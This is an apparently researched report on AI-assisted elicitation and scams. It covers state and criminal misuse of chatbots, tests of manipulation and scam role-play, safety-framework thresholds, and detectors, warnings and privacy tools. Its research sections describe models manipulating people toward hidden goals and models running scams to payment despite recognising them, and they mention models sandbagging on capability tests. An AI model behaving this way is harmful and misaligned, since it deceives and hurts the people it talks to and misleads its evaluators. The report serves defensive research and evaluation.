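OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes a small network of accounts that wrote in the name of three organisations, including Focus Lens News and a consultancy in Turkey called Visionary Advisory Group. The users regularly asked ChatGPT to translate messages from Chinese into English. Many of the messages seemed designed to start a conversation and eventually get information from the recipient. Some appeared on X as replies to journalists and researchers.

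The users also translated instructions stating that the consultancy wanted information about American economic and financial policy and would pay $2,000 an hour for an interview. Other messages contained offers to buy classified documents, which are closer to open bribery than to elicitation.

OpenAI inferred who was responsible from several clues. The users wrote in Chinese and were mostly active during business hours in mainland China. The consultancy's English website contained two Chinese characters, in its "contact us" menu. None of these is conclusive, since Taiwan and Singapore share China's time zone, and the website's characters are traditional ones, which are more common in Taiwan and Hong Kong than on the mainland.

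The evidence of purpose is stronger, because the users themselves described the organisations as cover for collecting intelligence. But some of their material read like marketing for influence campaigns, so they may have been contractors who exaggerated what they could do for a client. OpenAI did not name a government agency.

OpenAI also couldn't establish whether the approaches worked. The public accounts attracted little genuine attention, but there was too little evidence to judge the private messages.

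In February 2026 OpenAI described a similar case, which it called "Silver Lining Playbook". The users wrote emails from a supposed Hong Kong company, Nimbus Hub Consulting, offering paid advisory work to American state officials and to policy analysts in business and finance. The choice of characters was more informative in this case, because the users wrote in the simplified Chinese characters of the mainland while claiming to be in Hong Kong, where people normally use traditional ones.

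The users' instructions to ChatGPT followed much of the official advice on elicitation. The users wanted each email to establish the firm's authority, flatter the recipient by citing their public service as proof that they were ideal for the role, and offer generous rewards while staying vague about the work. They uploaded screenshots of the LinkedIn profile of one American in Shanghai so that ChatGPT could tailor the message. Their emails always tried to move the recipient quickly to a video call, and they also asked for help installing software that swaps faces in live video.

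OpenAI found no evidence that anyone replied, and could not tell whether the users had sent the emails. It acknowledged that some of the requests resembled ordinary recruitment. Several democratic governments have warned that foreign intelligence services pose as consultancies to recruit current and former officials, which makes OpenAI's interpretation more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

In both cases, ChatGPT helped with the initial approach, but people would have had to conduct any interview themselves. The translations in VAGue Focus may also have included later messages, but OpenAI could not identify the people contacted.

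### Longer conversations by state hackers

Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, has described AI-assisted "rapport-building phishing". According to Security Affairs' *Google: state-backed hackers exploit Gemini AI for cyber recon and attacks*, attackers hold realistic conversations over several messages to win the target's trust before sending malicious software. They want the target to open a file rather than reveal information, but elicitors also start by winning trust. These conversations aren't necessarily automated, since a human hacker could run one and have a model draft each reply. UNC2970, a group linked to North Korea, also used Google's Gemini model to research its targets.

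In February 2026, Google had not yet seen state hackers or influence operations gain abilities that fundamentally changed the threat. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing a growing shift among attackers from early experiments with generative models to "industrial-scale" use. Both descriptions can be true if attackers are mainly doing familiar things faster and more often.

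A Russian operation in Latin America shows how a false front can get information from people who think their work is honest. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a bogus research organisation called the Social Research Center. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the organisation hired local people who did research in good faith and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what the organisation published was these local researchers' own work.

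The operation was primarily propaganda meant to damage Ukraine's reputation, although its use of unwitting staff fits the Army's definition of elicitation. ChatGPT helped run the organisation, but deceiving the staff depended on a false identity and a real job.

### What the companies can see

An AI company mainly sees what people do with its own models. In one case, a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports also suggested that the wider effort used models, especially Chinese ones, running on the operators' own equipment, where OpenAI could not have observed their use.

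Scam compounds that avoid Chinese models are probably easier for American companies to observe than Chinese state operators are. Companies also miss activity on their own services. OpenAI began investigating the Poipet network after a tip from WhatsApp, and AP reports that OpenAI banned three accounts after the news agency shared its findings. Google can observe more than most companies because its reports also draw on Mandiant, its business that investigates break-ins.

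The operations that companies detect are unlikely to be typical, since some of the users practically identified themselves. One person in the Date Bait network gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice, and the VAGue Focus users had it translate statements about their own cover. A careful operator who asked only for a polite translation of an interview question would reveal much less. OpenAI (2025) says it looks for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges, which should help, but a cautious user can split the work between several services.

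It is even harder to tell whether these operations succeed than to detect them. Once a target joins a video call, the company whose model wrote the invitation has no record of what the target says. Scammers do mention results in their messages to ChatGPT, and those from Date Bait suggested that the gang was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. But OpenAI could not verify these claims, and workers who report to a violent employer have good reason to exaggerate.

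It is also unclear how much of any success is due to the model. OpenAI thinks targeted advertising was a key reason people responded to Date Bait. A gang with good advertisements and human receptionists might have done nearly as well, though it would have had to pay wages.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers used it to carry them out. This is evidence that the model also protects people, but not that it prevents more harm than it causes. A scammer can send one translated message to thousands of people, while someone who checks a suspicious message may protect only themselves. The estimate also depends on OpenAI recognising scams, and innocent-looking requests for friendly conversation are the hardest to recognise.

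National fraud figures can't settle the question either, because they don't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't. C4ADS notes that reported losses in the United States rose from $5.9 billion in 2021 to $12.5 billion in 2024. AP cites an estimate from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, that scams cost Americans nearly $200 billion in 2024. That is about 16 times the reported figure, presumably because most victims never make a report. According to Gressel and colleagues, models became the compounds' main writing tool only in 2024, so much of the increase in reported losses since 2021 probably had other causes.

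## Measuring the capability

Researchers have to decide what to count before they can compare models' skill at elicitation, and their choice can determine which system looks more dangerous. Zhan and colleagues counted every personal detail, while Zhang and colleagues, like the ViKing team, mainly looked for particular ones.

### How the measure changes the ranking

In a hypothetical comparison, chatbot A gets ten personal details from its typical user, five of them true, and chatbot B gets seven, six of them true. B gets more true details even though A gets more details overall.

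Sensitivity can reverse the order again. Suppose A's true details include the user's bank and date of birth, while its other three and all six of B's are everyday facts such as hobbies. If an everyday fact scores 1 and a sensitive one scores $w$, the totals for true details are:

$$A = 3 + 2w \qquad B = 6$$

A therefore leads whenever $w$ is above 1.5. Most people would probably give a bank a much higher weight, but no weight is objectively correct. The London team effectively set $w$ to 1 by counting details from all 103 categories equally.

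The table also uses an invented weight of 5 for sensitive facts and invented costs of 10 cents per conversation with A and 18 cents with B.

| Measure (all numbers invented) | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details obtained | 10 | 7 | A |
| True details | 5 | 6 | B |
| Share of details that are true | 50% | 86% | B |
| True details, weighted by sensitivity | 13 | 6 | A |
| Got the target fact, the user's bank | Yes | No | A |
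| Users who suspected a hidden purpose | 40% | 10% | B |
| Cost per true detail | 2 cents | 3 cents | A |

Uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with a model than with the best alternative, also depends on the measure. If a human caller gets eight true details at 50 cents each, neither chatbot offers uplift in the number of true details, but both are far cheaper per detail. Both also get many more true details than a web form that gets one per person. A claim of uplift therefore means little unless it specifies both the measure and the alternative.

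Rankings have also changed in real experiments, depending on which details were counted. When the Beijing chatbot sought a particular kind of information, the version that mentioned what other people do drew out the most details overall, at 3.71 per conversation, but only 0.31 of those were of the kind sought. The adaptive version drew out 3.24, of which 1.02 were on target. The paper's figures for the first version are slightly inconsistent, but the difference in on-target details is large.

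Suspicion is hard to measure because asking about it can prompt it, especially if researchers ask after revealing the deception, as the ViKing study did. It would be better to ask people, before telling them anything, what they think the chatbot was designed to find out. Researchers would also have to ask users of a harmless chatbot the same question for comparison. If 30% of the malicious chatbot's users and 20% of the harmless one's answer "personal information", the malicious chatbot's behaviour can account for only about ten percentage points.

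### OpenAI's games between models

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, a safety report on a model released in February 2025, describes two automated tests of manipulation. In MakeMeSay, which OpenAI classed as a test of social engineering, one model receives a codeword such as "crate" and tries to get a second model to say it. The second model is then told about the game and tries to guess the word. The first model must not say the word first, and it wins only if the second model says the word and then fails to identify it.

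OpenAI ran 32 conversations for each codeword, always with GPT-4o as the target. GPT-4.5 won 72% of its games. OpenAI also tested deep research, its system for long research tasks, without web access. It won 24%, fewer than GPT-4o did.

Like elicitation, MakeMeSay requires a model to get something from the target while hiding what it is after, in this case a codeword. Asking the target to guess the codeword tests concealment more directly than a questionnaire about trust. But the target has no reason to avoid saying a word like "crate", so the game tests whether a model can steer a conversation, not whether it can overcome someone's reluctance to discuss something private, such as their debts.

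In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of 1,000 conversations, more often than any other model. Deep research collected the most money, 21% of the $100,000 available. OpenAI found that GPT-4.5 tended to ask for as little as $2 or $3, which often worked but raised less in total. A test of elicitation could have the same problem, since a chatbot could achieve a high success rate by asking only for trivial details, such as a person's favourite colour.

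OpenAI described the scores as probable lower bounds on how well a model can manipulate GPT-4o, because better supporting software or prompting might raise them. Neither game included people, so the scores could be too high or too low for human targets. The results are also nearly two years old, and newer models have long since overtaken the ones tested.

### Google DeepMind's trials with people

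Google DeepMind has tested manipulation on people on a much larger scale than any trial of elicitation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments using Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India.

Participants first gave their view of a public policy, two investments or two food supplements. About a third then read a set of one-sided information cards. The rest chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. It was also instructed to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear, with half of these people and not to deceive the other half. Everyone then gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The funds, supplements and charities were all fictitious.

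The researchers measured propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative techniques, separately from efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour. In the policy chats, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative technique when it had instructions to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Yet the two versions often had similar effects on people. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with smaller changes in belief, though this doesn't show that the appeals caused the difference.

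Counting a chatbot's personal questions is much easier than finding out what people reveal, but it doesn't measure how much information the chatbot obtains. In the London study, a count of questions would not have shown that the reciprocal chatbot obtained less personal information than the other malicious ones.

The results also varied by subject and country. Both versions of the model clearly beat the cards on investments. On supplements, the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a result from one setting may not hold in another. That is a good reason not to treat the London or Beijing figures as a measure of a model's general capability.

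Neither OpenAI's games nor Google DeepMind's experiments measured whether a model can get personal information from people. Persuasion and elicitation share some skills, such as building rapport, but may depend on different things. Akbulut and colleagues review large experiments on political persuasion led by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute. In those experiments, the amount of factual information in a model's replies mattered more than personalisation or the size of the model. A chatbot that gives people many facts may change their minds about a tax without learning anything about them.

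Other evaluations also focus on persuasion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the state-backed Chinese institute Shanghai AI Lab, includes persuasion and manipulation among seven areas of risk. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested only whether models would try to persuade someone of something harmful. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never did, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Willingness and skill need separate tests, because a refusal doesn't show what a model could do if an operator got round its safeguards, and a model that always complies may still be bad at the task.

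### How safety frameworks treat manipulation

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that commit them to measuring certain dangerous abilities and adding safeguards when a model reaches a set threshold. None of the thresholds discussed here is specifically about eliciting personal information, though some cover parts of it.

OpenAI used to track persuasion, and it rated GPT-4.5 as a medium risk. Its earlier framework warned that a model with the highest level of persuasive ability would be a powerful weapon for "extracting secrets", among other things. In April 2025 OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed the category. The new version tracks only abilities that create a risk meeting five criteria:

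- There is a plausible route from the ability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the ability.
- The harm could be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm is new, in that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI stated that persuasion did not fit these criteria, without going through them one by one, and added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people use its models. In the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI had already noted that real influence operations often depend on repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which its tests of persuasive ability didn't capture.

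Elicitation would meet some of the same criteria better than others. It has a plausible route to harm, and researchers could measure the ability with some effort. Human fraudsters already do it, but a large fall in cost counts as something new under OpenAI's wording. Victims can't take back what they disclose, though a bank can sometimes recover the money. Severity is the hardest criterion to meet. American losses to scams of all kinds may be approaching $200 billion a year, but a model's skill at asking questions would account for only part of any increase.

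OpenAI's framework still includes social engineering, within a category called long-range autonomy. This category covers models that could carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, including any social engineering the attack required. OpenAI studies the category but has not set a threshold for it. The category also wouldn't cover an operator who instructs a chatbot to learn where its users bank.

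Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Under Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, to a degree that would reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. Google DeepMind (2026) presented the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues as part of the work on tracking models with this capability.

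Revealing a secret is a behaviour, so a model that was extremely good at elicitation could in principle reach Google's threshold. But the published experiments wouldn't detect this, because they measured other behaviours, such as signing petitions and investing money.

Meta's approach comes closest to covering the scams that rely on elicitation. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that it starts from harmful outcomes and works back to the abilities that would enable them. One of these outcomes is widespread economic damage from long-running scams. In that scenario, a model automates everything from grooming the victim to moving the money, for much less than criminals now charge for such services. A chatbot that only collected personal information for humans to use would not meet that description.

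### Should elicitation have its own threshold?

One argument for a separate threshold is that companies may not test for a danger unless they have committed to doing so. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category and did not even list it among the areas it said it would study further. Another argument is that tests of persuasion could miss elicitation. A model might get much better at getting people to talk while its score for changing their minds stayed the same.

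The potential for small harms to add up also supports a threshold. A chatbot could slightly harm each of millions of people, but a framework designed for catastrophes focuses on single events of enormous severity. Akbulut and colleagues similarly argue that manipulation that harms individuals only slightly may do serious harm across a society.

The strongest argument against a threshold is that models passed any simple version of it years ago. The London chatbots ran on models that anyone could download in 2024. If the threshold were the ability to get personal information while hiding the purpose, holding back a new model would achieve little, because operators could use an old one. Under its framework, Google considers what other public models can already do when it judges the risk of a release.

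A higher threshold would have to specify how far a model can surpass existing ones before it is too capable, and no accepted test measures that. It could also include useful systems, since a model that excels at taking medical histories would probably score well. Google argues that very costly security isn't justified for models capable of manipulation, because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. The same argument probably applies to elicitation.

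These objections are more persuasive against a threshold that would block a model's release than against one that would require testing. Google's 2026 framework has a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. It currently covers biological and similar weapons, and models that might undermine human control, but Google says it may add other risks. Elicitation would fit better in this tier than among potential catastrophes.

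A threshold based on cost would be easier to define than one based on general skill. Jackson and colleagues describe a precedent from the AI company Magic, whose cyber threshold includes a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs. For elicitation, the threshold might compare the cost of getting a verified fact from a stranger using AI with the cost of using a human caller. The result would depend heavily on whose wages the comparison used. Somebody would also have to check the company's figures. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google's framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

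### What a sound test would need

The secrets are the hardest part of a test to design. If participants talk about their real lives, researchers usually can't check what they say, and checking would invade their privacy. Researchers can check every answer if they invent the secrets, but then participants have little reason to protect them.

A test could use harmless facts as secrets. Several weeks beforehand, participants could fill in a long questionnaire that asked for a few trivial facts, such as the make of their phone or their least favourite school subject. The chatbot would then try to learn those facts. Researchers could check what it learned against the questionnaire and see which facts it had failed to get.

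People don't closely guard the make of their phone, so researchers could also give each participant a private code and warn them that revealing it would reduce their payment. Akbulut and colleagues put participants' bonuses at stake in a similar way. A few dollars is little compared with the money in a bank account, but it would give participants a reason to withhold the code. The researchers could pay everyone in full afterwards.

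The comparison groups should include a human with the same target and the same amount of time, a form, and a chatbot with no hidden task. They would also have to be much larger than in most trials so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly this many people:

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

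In the ViKing study, the human hacker succeeded with 50% of people and the model with 40%. Detecting a gap of that size would take about 385 people per group, but the study had 20 per group. Even detecting a gap between 50% and 30% would take about 90 per group.

Getting consent is difficult because researchers have to hide the study's purpose at first, as the London and Beijing teams did. Participants in Beijing could leave at any time, have their data deleted and still be paid, but nobody asked for deletion. The ViKing team instead recruited only people who had agreed to be deceived, which probably makes participants more suspicious.

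Researchers also have to protect what participants reveal. The London team ran both its chatbots and its counting software on university computers, so no outside company received the conversations. The Beijing study used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write all the replies, so users' messages went to OpenAI, although the company's policy was not to train on such data. Testing the newest commercial models will usually require sending participants' messages to an outside company too, unless the developer runs the test itself.

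Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video and written explanation, followed by a compulsory quiz to make sure they had understood. Debriefing after a test of elicitation should disclose any deception and also show participants what the chatbot learned about them, including anything it inferred. Otherwise someone who mentioned a tram might agree to let the researchers keep the conversation without realising that it reveals their city.

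The model can also distort the results by refusing the task, or by recognising the test and deliberately doing badly. A test of capability should therefore use a version that rarely refuses, as OpenAI's framework requires for the dangers it tracks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks. A test of elicitation would need a similar check.

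Trials with hundreds of people are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model, so companies will be tempted to use simulated users instead. Simulated users can give unrealistic answers, and they can also change how the tested model behaves. In the Google DeepMind experiments, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often in artificially generated conversations than with real participants, which Akbulut and colleagues attribute to differences in how real and simulated people behave.

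Simulated users could still be useful if they ranked models in the right order. Suppose three models get a secret from 80%, 60% and 40% of simulated users, but from only 30%, 22% and 15% of real people. The simulation greatly exaggerates the danger but ranks the models correctly. But three models would fall into the right order by chance one time in six, so this would be weak evidence that the simulation works. With five models, the chance falls to one in 120. Researchers would also have to repeat the comparison from time to time, particularly if developers began training models on the simulated users used to test them.

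## Tests of filters, warnings and privacy tools

Safeguards against elicitation can work on the model provider's side or on the side of the person being questioned. Researchers have tested both kinds, but mostly on scams that end in a request for money or on attempts to change people's minds, so the results apply only indirectly to elicitation.

### Filters that check one message at a time

AI companies offer developers moderation tools that check messages for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested three of these tools (Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective) on 250 AI-written romance-baiting conversations. Each conversation covered seven days of small talk and trust-building, and ended before a senior scammer would ask for money. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to write the conversations because they considered it unethical to send real victims' messages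 to outside companies. Three experts on these scams checked 40% of the conversations.

The tools detected 0.0% of the scams. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of the conversations, Llama Guard 2.0% and Perspective 1.6%, but when the researchers read the flagged messages, they found that every flag was a mistake. OpenAI's tool had classed one affectionate remark about the other person's awkwardness as harassment.

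The filters failed because each message was friendly and harmless on its own. A single question about someone's job or weekend doesn't reveal what the asker plans to do with the answer. Llama Guard did much better when the wording made the scam obvious, flagging 97.6% of fake tax demands and 75.6% of scams involving a fake overpayment. The other two tools caught neither kind because their designers built them mainly to find abusive language.

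The 18.8% also reflects how small errors accumulate. A conversation counted as flagged if any message in it triggered the filter, and a week's conversation contained 210 to 350 messages. If the errors were spread evenly, OpenAI's tool made only about one mistake in every 1,300 messages.

Companies' rules that a model must admit to being an AI when asked also failed in the team's tests.

### What refusals miss

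Squire had ten current models play the seller in an advance-payment scam and found that their refusals to take part were a poor guide to whether the buyer lost money. Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 of its conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 refused or warned the buyer in seven, but the buyer paid in advance in only 25 because the model usually agreed to accept payment on delivery. Meta's Muse Spark stopped to warn the buyer in 55 conversations, but the buyer paid in 58 of the other 65.

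Recognising the scam didn't always stop a model either. In 472 conversations, the model acting as the seller identified a possible scam in its messages or readable reasoning, and 133 of these conversations still ended in payment. In such cases, the models tended to reason about whether the seller was honest, not about the buyer's risk. One model selling nonexistent furniture reasoned that it did intend to deliver it.

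Models that refuse to run an advance-fee scam might still agree to elicit personal information, because that task is harder to recognise as harmful. Demanding money from a stranger in advance is a well-known warning sign, whereas being friendly and learning where the user lives is close to what an ordinary assistant with a memory does. The models that Zhan and colleagues used in London refused only when the instructions stated the purpose plainly.

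### Detectors that read whole conversations

Gressel and colleagues suggest looking for patterns across a conversation, such as unusually fast-growing intimacy followed by talk of money. Several teams have built detectors that do this. *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (2025) presents one that considers the sensitive information exchanged, the target's personality and the other person's strategy.

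*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a detector that keeps a running summary of the conversation. It makes its first assessment after three messages, then checks every few messages, or more often if the threat seems to be rising. The researchers ran it on 83 real romance frauds, half of which were longer than about 470 messages. It flagged all 83, typically by the sixth message. The part that judges messages separately caught only about 7% when used alone.

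This collection contained no innocent conversations, so a detector that flagged everything would also have scored 100%. The team's second test used 128 scams of eight types and 150 innocent conversations. The detector caught 126 scams (98.4%) and wrongly flagged four innocent conversations (2.7%). Most of the innocent conversations came from standard research collections and looked nothing like scams, so the researchers wrote 76 more that began as a scam might, for instance with a wrong number or a message from a recruiter, but ended harmlessly. The detector wrongly flagged five of these (6.6%). Adnan and colleagues call this a realistic upper bound on false alarms, but with so few conversations the true rate could be as high as 14.5%.

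Access to the full conversation mattered more than the system's elaborate design. The same underlying model detected 97.6% of the romance frauds when it was simply given the whole conversation at once, but only 48.2% when it was given the last six messages.

One of the two scams that the detector missed read like an ordinary friendly chat and ended before anyone mentioned an investment, a payment, a link or a secret. A chatbot used only to elicit personal information might never mention any of these.

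Detectors also vary greatly with the model they use. *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 300 artificial conversations between a renter and someone offering a home. The scams led up to a request to upload documents and pay a fee. At up to five points in each conversation, each model could let it continue, advise the renter to verify something, warn them or tell them to stop. Any response except letting it continue counted as an intervention.

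| Model | Intervened in scams (240) | Intervened in honest conversations (60) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 (24%) | 19 (32%) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 120 (50%) | 1 (2%) |
| GPT-4o | 133 (55%) | 12 (20%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 231 (96%) | 1 (2%) |

Llama objected to honest conversations more often than to scams. It intervened in 32.5% of scams with openly suspicious wording but only 17.5% of those with neutral wording, so scammers could have avoided some interventions by using neutral wording. Whenever Claude intervened, it did so before the scammer asked for documents or money. But it often misidentified the problem when the other person had no control over the property, naming it correctly in only 16 of 60 cases. A renter who receives the wrong warning might check the agent's identity, find that it is genuine, and go ahead.

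The scammers' messages were fixed in advance, so they could not respond when a renter became suspicious, whereas a real scammer could explain away the warning.

### The base-rate problem

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if malicious conversations are rare. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is malicious. A detector catches 99% of malicious conversations (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones (its false-positive rate). Out of a million conversations, 100 are malicious and 999,900 are innocent. The number of innocent conversations it flags for each malicious one is:

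$$\frac{999{,}900 \times 0.01}{100 \times 0.99} = \frac{9{,}999}{99} = 101$$

A provider that banned everyone the detector flagged would ban about 100 innocent people for each guilty one. At the rates Adnan and colleagues measured in their mixed test, it would ban about 274 innocent people per guilty one.

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 for correct flags to equal false ones. If a detector made no mistakes on $n$ innocent conversations, its real false-positive rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$, so confirming a rate of one in 10,000 would take around 30,000 innocent conversations without a single false alarm. None of the tests above used more than 250.

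The problem is much smaller where malicious conversations are more common. If one in ten messages from strangers on a dating site begins a scam, the same detector will make about 11 correct flags for every false one. This favours running a detector on conversations with unknown contacts rather than on everything people say to a chatbot.

A provider can also judge a whole chatbot instead of each conversation. Out of 1,000 conversations, the detector would flag about 990 if the chatbot was malicious and about ten if it was honest. This assumes that false alarms occur at random, but an honest debt-advice chatbot has to ask about income and bank accounts and might trigger the detector almost every time.

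False alarms do less harm if the response is a warning instead of a ban, but people who see many mistaken warnings may start to ignore them all.

### Labels on manipulative replies

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, October 2026) tested warnings during a conversation. In the study, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a subject they felt unsure about, such as managing money, while the chatbot secretly tried to move them towards a harmful belief. For 238 of them, an interface called DISARM interrupted after the chatbot's third reply with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM labelled each reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic and explained what hidden aim it might serve.

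Participants rated how true the belief was on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Those without DISARM moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position, while those with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Those with DISARM also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less. Confidence in the final belief rose by about 11 points in both groups, and DISARM had no detectable effect on it.

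Even with the labels, people rarely confronted the chatbot. About 40% of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives. People much more often argued with what it said or asked it to be more specific.

The experiment doesn't show which part of DISARM worked. The other participants received no warning, so the opening notice alone might have produced much of the effect. No one used DISARM with an honest chatbot either, so the study can't show whether the labels would also have made people distrust good advice.

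The biggest obstacle to using DISARM is that the labels it displayed came from the malicious chatbot, which, before each reply, recorded the tactic it was about to use. A real fraudster would not provide these labels. The team first tried using a model to identify tactics from the text alone, but its agreement with two human coders was barely better than chance (0.01 to 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement). The coders agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49). The result therefore shows what accurate labels could achieve, but nobody yet knows how to produce them.

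DISARM also measured beliefs, not disclosure. Zhang and colleagues propose a warning designed for elicitation, which would appear when a chatbot keeps asking for sensitive details that the task doesn't require. They also suggest letting people practise spotting manipulative tactics in a simulated chat, but they tested neither idea. A request for an address may be easier for software to detect than an attempt to make someone feel guilty, but the software would still have to determine whether the task requires the address.

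### Privacy panels

A privacy panel checks what the user is about to send, so it doesn't depend on identifying the chatbot's purpose. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) built one into a copy of ChatGPT's interface for *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*. When a message contained a name, email address, phone number, postal address, social security number or date of birth, the panel appeared before the message was sent. The user could then replace the detail with a label or a false detail, make it less specific, or send it unchanged.

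Ten computer science students used the chatbot for tasks such as searching a housing contract, first without the panel and then with it a few days later. Eight shared most of the sensitive details in the documents when they worked without the panel. Once the panel was added, nine tried to send something that it flagged. Three of the nine then disguised every flagged detail, five disguised some, and one sent everything unchanged.

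The panel deliberately ignored some kinds of information, such as bank account numbers. Only one student tried to find and remove these details, although four others noticed them or realised there might be some. A tool that catches the obvious items may lead people to assume it has caught everything.

The study had ten students, so it can show how people might use a panel but not how often. Every student used the panel in the second session, so practice may explain some of the change. The documents were invented, although the researchers encouraged students to treat them as real.

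*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), by the same team, examines what students remembered at least a week later. All ten now mentioned masking details as a way to protect themselves, up from three before the study, but only four mentioned leaving sensitive information out altogether, down from ten. Their views on why privacy matters changed little overall.

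The students tended to remove what seemed irrelevant to the task and keep what they thought the chatbot needed, which a malicious chatbot could exploit. Users in the Beijing trial often thought the chatbot needed their answers, so they might have let those answers through even with a panel. A panel that checks for names and numbers would also miss indirect clues, such as a mention of the local tram.

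### Editing the transcript afterwards

Li and colleagues tested a tool that works after the conversation ends. A chatbot interviewed 188 Americans about using AI in job interviews. Afterwards, 66 submitted the transcript as it was, 62 could edit it freely, and 60 could edit it with help from a model, which marked identifying details and suggested replacing each with a label or vaguer wording.

Editing with the model's help removed 41.2% of the identifying details, while free editing increased them by 2.6% because some people added to their answers. Both groups felt about equally in control of their privacy, so their sense of control was a poor measure of how well they were protected.

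The edited transcripts remained useful for research. On a scale from 0 to 8 covering relevance, clarity and detail, answers averaged 4.95 when edited with the model's help and 4.92 when unedited. A loss of more than about 0.2 points is therefore unlikely. The paper reports no significant difference across the three groups, although its confidence intervals suggest that freely edited answers, which averaged 5.24, may have been slightly better. A language model scored the answers, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of human scorers.

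Participants who had revealed the most identifying details removed a smaller share of them with the tool. The quarter with the most details started with 13 on average and removed 36% of them, while the quarter with the fewest started with between three and four and removed 62%. Someone who had revealed a lot could still be easy to identify from what remained, as experiments on text anonymisation also suggest.

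Editing a conversation afterwards can protect people from a data leak or from the readers of a published interview, but not from the operator of a malicious chatbot, who has already received the original messages.

### Chatbots outside a provider's reach

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The company that made the model then can't read the conversations, filter them or close the operator's account. The London chatbots ran this way. The model may still refuse some instructions, but an operator can try other models until one refuses less. Six of the ten models in Squire's test appear to be open-weight, and buyers paid in 76% of those models' conversations, compared with 40% for the other four. Buyers paid OpenAI's closed model 75% of the time and never paid Grok, so whether a model is open or closed doesn't fully explain the gap.

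Messaging and dating services can still watch for scams, whichever AI model the scammer uses. Gressel and colleagues report that scammers respond by moving promising targets to encrypted apps, where the service can't read the messages.

The researchers built DISARM and the privacy panel into the chatbot's own interface, which a fraudster would not do. Tools on the user's side still work with a fraudster's chatbot if the user can install them. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues describe an earlier tool, Rescriber, that checks messages in the user's browser. It could work on a fraudster's website, but not inside a fraudster's own app.

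Open-weight models can help defenders too. Adnan and colleagues built their detector on them so that people wouldn't have to send private conversations to an AI company. But its main model, with 671 billion weights, and the smaller alternative, with 72 billion, are both too large for an ordinary phone or laptop. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the two models in the housing test that would fit on a laptop, did worst. Both date from 2024, and newer small models may do much better.

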